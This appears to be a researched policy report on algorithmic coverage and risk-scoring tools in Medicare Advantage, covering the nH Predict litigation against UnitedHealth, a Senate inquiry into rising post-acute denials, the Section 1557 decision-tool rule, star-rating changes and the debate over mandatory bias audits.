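Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in federal court in Minnesota on 14 November 2023, seeking to represent other members as a class. They allege that the companies used nH Predict in place of doctors to deny covered care, and that UnitedHealth knew the tool had "a 90% error rate", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*.

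Error rates based on successful appeals need careful interpretation because few people appeal. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 Medicare Advantage organisations in June 2024. Patients and providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. Out of 1,000 denials, that is about 180 appeals and 171 reversals. The insurers' own reviews therefore found at least 17% of the denials to be wrong, but these figures can't establish how many of the 820 unappealed denials were also wrong.

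naviHealth handled half of all the requests in that review. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% at insurers that handled requests themselves, and insurers reversed 97% of its denials on appeal. These figures concern admission to a facility and do not measure nH Predict's accuracy.

In its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026), UnitedHealth Group calls the central allegation, that nH Predict made coverage decisions, a "faulty premise". Its *Second Amended Answer to Amended Complaint* (2026) denies any liability. The two sides' accounts are closer than they sound, because a doctor could sign every denial and still follow the forecast nearly every time.

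### What the Senate inquiry found

The subcommittee's majority staff, who worked for its Democratic chairman, Richard Blumenthal, reviewed more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. The three insurers cover nearly 60% of Medicare Advantage members. The staff looked at prior authorization, in which a plan must approve care before it will pay. UnitedHealthcare's initial denials rose steeply for post-acute care, meaning care after a hospital stay, but hardly changed overall:

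| Requests to UnitedHealthcare | Denied in 2019 | Denied in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All types of care | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| All post-acute care | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| Skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 12.6% |

The rise came while the company was automating parts of its reviews. One model sorted requests into automatic approvals and cases for manual review. In early tests of it, reviewers worked faster and denied more requests. According to the company's minutes, the extra denials were due to evidence that the original review had missed. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations acknowledges that the minutes do not show that the model took decisions away from clinicians.

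A January 2022 presentation comes closer to what the lawsuit alleges. According to its notes, a naviHealth coordinator "completes nH Predict to determine optimal" placement while the patient is still in hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the staff that the notes were wrong if they implied that the tool decided admissions.

The inquiry therefore showed that denials rose, but not that nH Predict caused the rise. In 2022, naviHealth was also in its first full year of managing these requests, and the new contractor's staff and procedures could have contributed. The table also counts refusals to admit people, while the lawsuit is mostly about payments that stopped during a stay.

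CMS said in a February 2024 memo that a plan may use an algorithm to assist a coverage decision, but must base the decision on the individual patient's history, the doctor's recommendation and the clinical notes rather than on a larger data set. In December 2024 CMS proposed further limits on insurers' use of AI and more detailed reporting, but it left both out of its April 2025 final rule, according to Blumenthal's (2025) letter to UnitedHealthcare.

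Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley wrote to the three insurers again in 2026. They asked for records on algorithms and for yearly counts of notices ending nursing-facility coverage, appeals against those notices and successful appeals, all by 28 July. *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, published by Blumenthal's office, gives the full list of requests. The counts would be much more informative than the admission figures about the setting in which nH Predict is used.

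### Where the case stands

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because the Medicare Act overrides the state laws behind them. The remaining two concern the insurance contract. UnitedHealthcare said in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the plaintiffs say the company broke that promise. At trial, the court would therefore have to decide who or what made the decisions, but not whether the forecasts were accurate or fair.

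The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, gave the plaintiffs many of the internal records they sought. UnitedHealth must produce documents from 2017 onwards on what nH Predict was for, how it works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgement. It must also produce records of projected savings, staff incentives and oversight by its AI Review Board. But the court held that the tool's data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines were not relevant to the contract claims. Without patient-level data, the plaintiffs could not carry out an audit like the one in 2019.

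By August 2026 nobody had given a deposition on the facts. The parties were arguing over a newer theory of damages, under which members overpaid for their insurance. UnitedHealth argues that private lawsuits cannot challenge rates that a regulator has approved. On 1 September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) let the company add that defence, gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts and asked both sides to propose other new dates.

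In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the plaintiffs to ask the court to certify a class. The case was to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. These dates may have changed since. The court's published orders up to September included no ruling on whether the allegations were true.

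### The federal rule on decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) defines these as any tool or method, automated or not, that an organisation uses to support clinical decision-making.

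The regulation applies to organisations that receive money from the Department of Health and Human Services, to the department's own programmes, and to the insurance exchanges. It covers Medicare Advantage plans and the hospitals and practices that Medicare pays, but not a software company that only sells them a score.

The rule does not mention care management, but it very probably covers a list of patients for nurses to call. McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, a law firm's guide, includes tools that guide disease management or determine eligibility. The National Law Review explains that billing tools fall outside the rule when they have nothing to do with clinical decisions. The rule therefore probably covers the CMS-HCC score when a practice uses it to choose patients, but not when Medicare uses it to set a plan's payment.

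An organisation must not discriminate through such a tool. Since 1 May 2025, it has also had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of its tools use inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool it identifies.

The regulation does not define "reasonable efforts". In the preamble to the 2024 rule, the department listed factors it might consider, including an organisation's size and resources, what the tool's developer had told the organisation about possible discrimination, and whether the organisation had a process for evaluating its tools. A national insurer should therefore have to do more than a rural practice. The regulation does not require either to run a statistical test or publish a result.

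Risk scores may still use race as an input, but a practice that relies on such a score has a duty to reduce the risk of discrimination. This duty applies to Maryland practices that rely on the state's score, even though the model's race weights move Black and Hispanic patients up the list.

A score that leaves out race can still fall under the duty if it uses another listed input, such as age or sex. Nearly every claims-based score uses both, including the commercial score in the 2019 audit. Once a tool uses any listed input, the text covers the risk of discrimination in general. On a plain reading, a hospital would therefore have to consider racial bias in that score too, although this reading seems untested in court. A score built only from past costs would fall outside the duty because costs do not measure race, but the general ban on discrimination would still apply.

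The department's Office for Civil Rights enforces the rule. It can demand information, order an organisation to remedy discrimination and start proceedings to cut off federal funds. Its orders can cover people who would have been in a programme if the discrimination had not occurred. This power suits care management, where the people harmed are those who were never contacted. They are unlikely to complain, since they don't know they were considered.

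On 16 July 2026, the federal code still contained the 2024 version of the regulation. The regulation does not appear to have led to any public enforcement action over a care management score.

### A reward that never began

Each Medicare Advantage plan gets a star rating for quality, which affects its bonus. Medicare had also planned to add a Health Equity Index to the ratings, which would have rewarded plans that did well for members who were eligible for both Medicare and Medicaid, disabled or receiving a low-income subsidy, according to Reed Smith's *CMS makes structural changes to Star Ratings system for Medicare Advantage*. The index was to replace an older reward for high performance across many measures, starting with the 2027 ratings.

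CMS later renamed it the Excellent Health Outcomes for All reward. In November 2025 CMS proposed dropping the reward, and it did so in a final rule on 2 April 2026, which *When Stars Realign* (Winters, 2026) analyses. The older reward stays. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS locks in MA star ratings overhaul*, CMS said its changes to the ratings would encourage high performance across all enrollees and remove "duplicative and burdensome" requirements.

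But an average can hide poor care for a small group. Suppose a tenth of a plan's members are disadvantaged and 60% of them get a recommended check, compared with 90% of everyone else. The plan's overall figure is 87%. Closing the gap would raise it only three points, so the plan has little to gain from the extra work.

The equity reward would have strengthened that incentive and given plans more reason to check whether their care management lists left these members out. It would not have required a direct review of any risk score, and its groups were not defined by race or language. CMS expects its ratings changes to cost Medicare $18.56 billion from 2027 to 2036, according to Crowell's *CMS Finalizes CY 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rule*, but that total also includes the removal of 11 quality measures, so it is not the cost of dropping the reward alone.

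### Should audits be compulsory?

Supporters of mandatory audits can argue that the existing routes have revealed little. New York's inquiry produced no public result, and after nearly three years of litigation the plaintiffs have not gained access to nH Predict's data or rules. Appeals exposed many bad denials of nursing-facility admissions, but care management has no appeals, so an audit may be the only way to find the people a score has missed. Consumer Reports, a consumer group, adds that bias can enter through incomplete data or stand-ins for protected characteristics, so leaving race out of a score does not rule out bias.

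The Senate staff proposed that CMS collect prior authorization denial figures for each type of care and audit insurers whose denial rates jump. In a modest version for care management, plans could report how many people they flagged, reached and enrolled in each group, and regulators could examine the plans with the widest gaps between groups.

Small organisations can fairly object to the cost of a required audit. A practice with 700 Medicare patients and places for 3% of them has 21 people on its list. If four are dually eligible, one unusual patient can change the result, so the practice would pay for an audit that could not tell bias from chance. The objection is weaker for a national company, since the maker of Impact Pro repeated the 2019 analysis with data it already had. It would make sense to require audits from developers and large plans and let practices rely on their results.

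Companies also object that disclosure would give away trade secrets. Publishing a whole formula could help competitors, and publishing a payment formula could also help plans find profitable diagnoses. But an auditor can test a score without publishing its formula, by comparing its outputs with patients' later health. A buyer mainly needs to know the label, the population used to build the model, and how ill people in each group are at the cut-off. Maryland goes further and publishes its weights, though a public programme has less to lose commercially.

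Organisations might abandon scores to avoid legal trouble and go back to referrals, which can also favour patients who see a doctor regularly. The Connecticut General Assembly's *ACA Section 1557 Fact Sheet* describes the federal provision as "not intended to hinder the use of such tools". The rule also covers non-automated methods, so replacing software with a paper checklist would not avoid it. There is little evidence on whether such duties have made anyone give up a useful score.

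A badly designed audit requirement could also give false reassurance. The 2019 score would have passed a test against the label it was trained to predict, so a useful rule would have to require a separate measure of health. It would also have to specify which fairness test to use, since the usual ones conflict.
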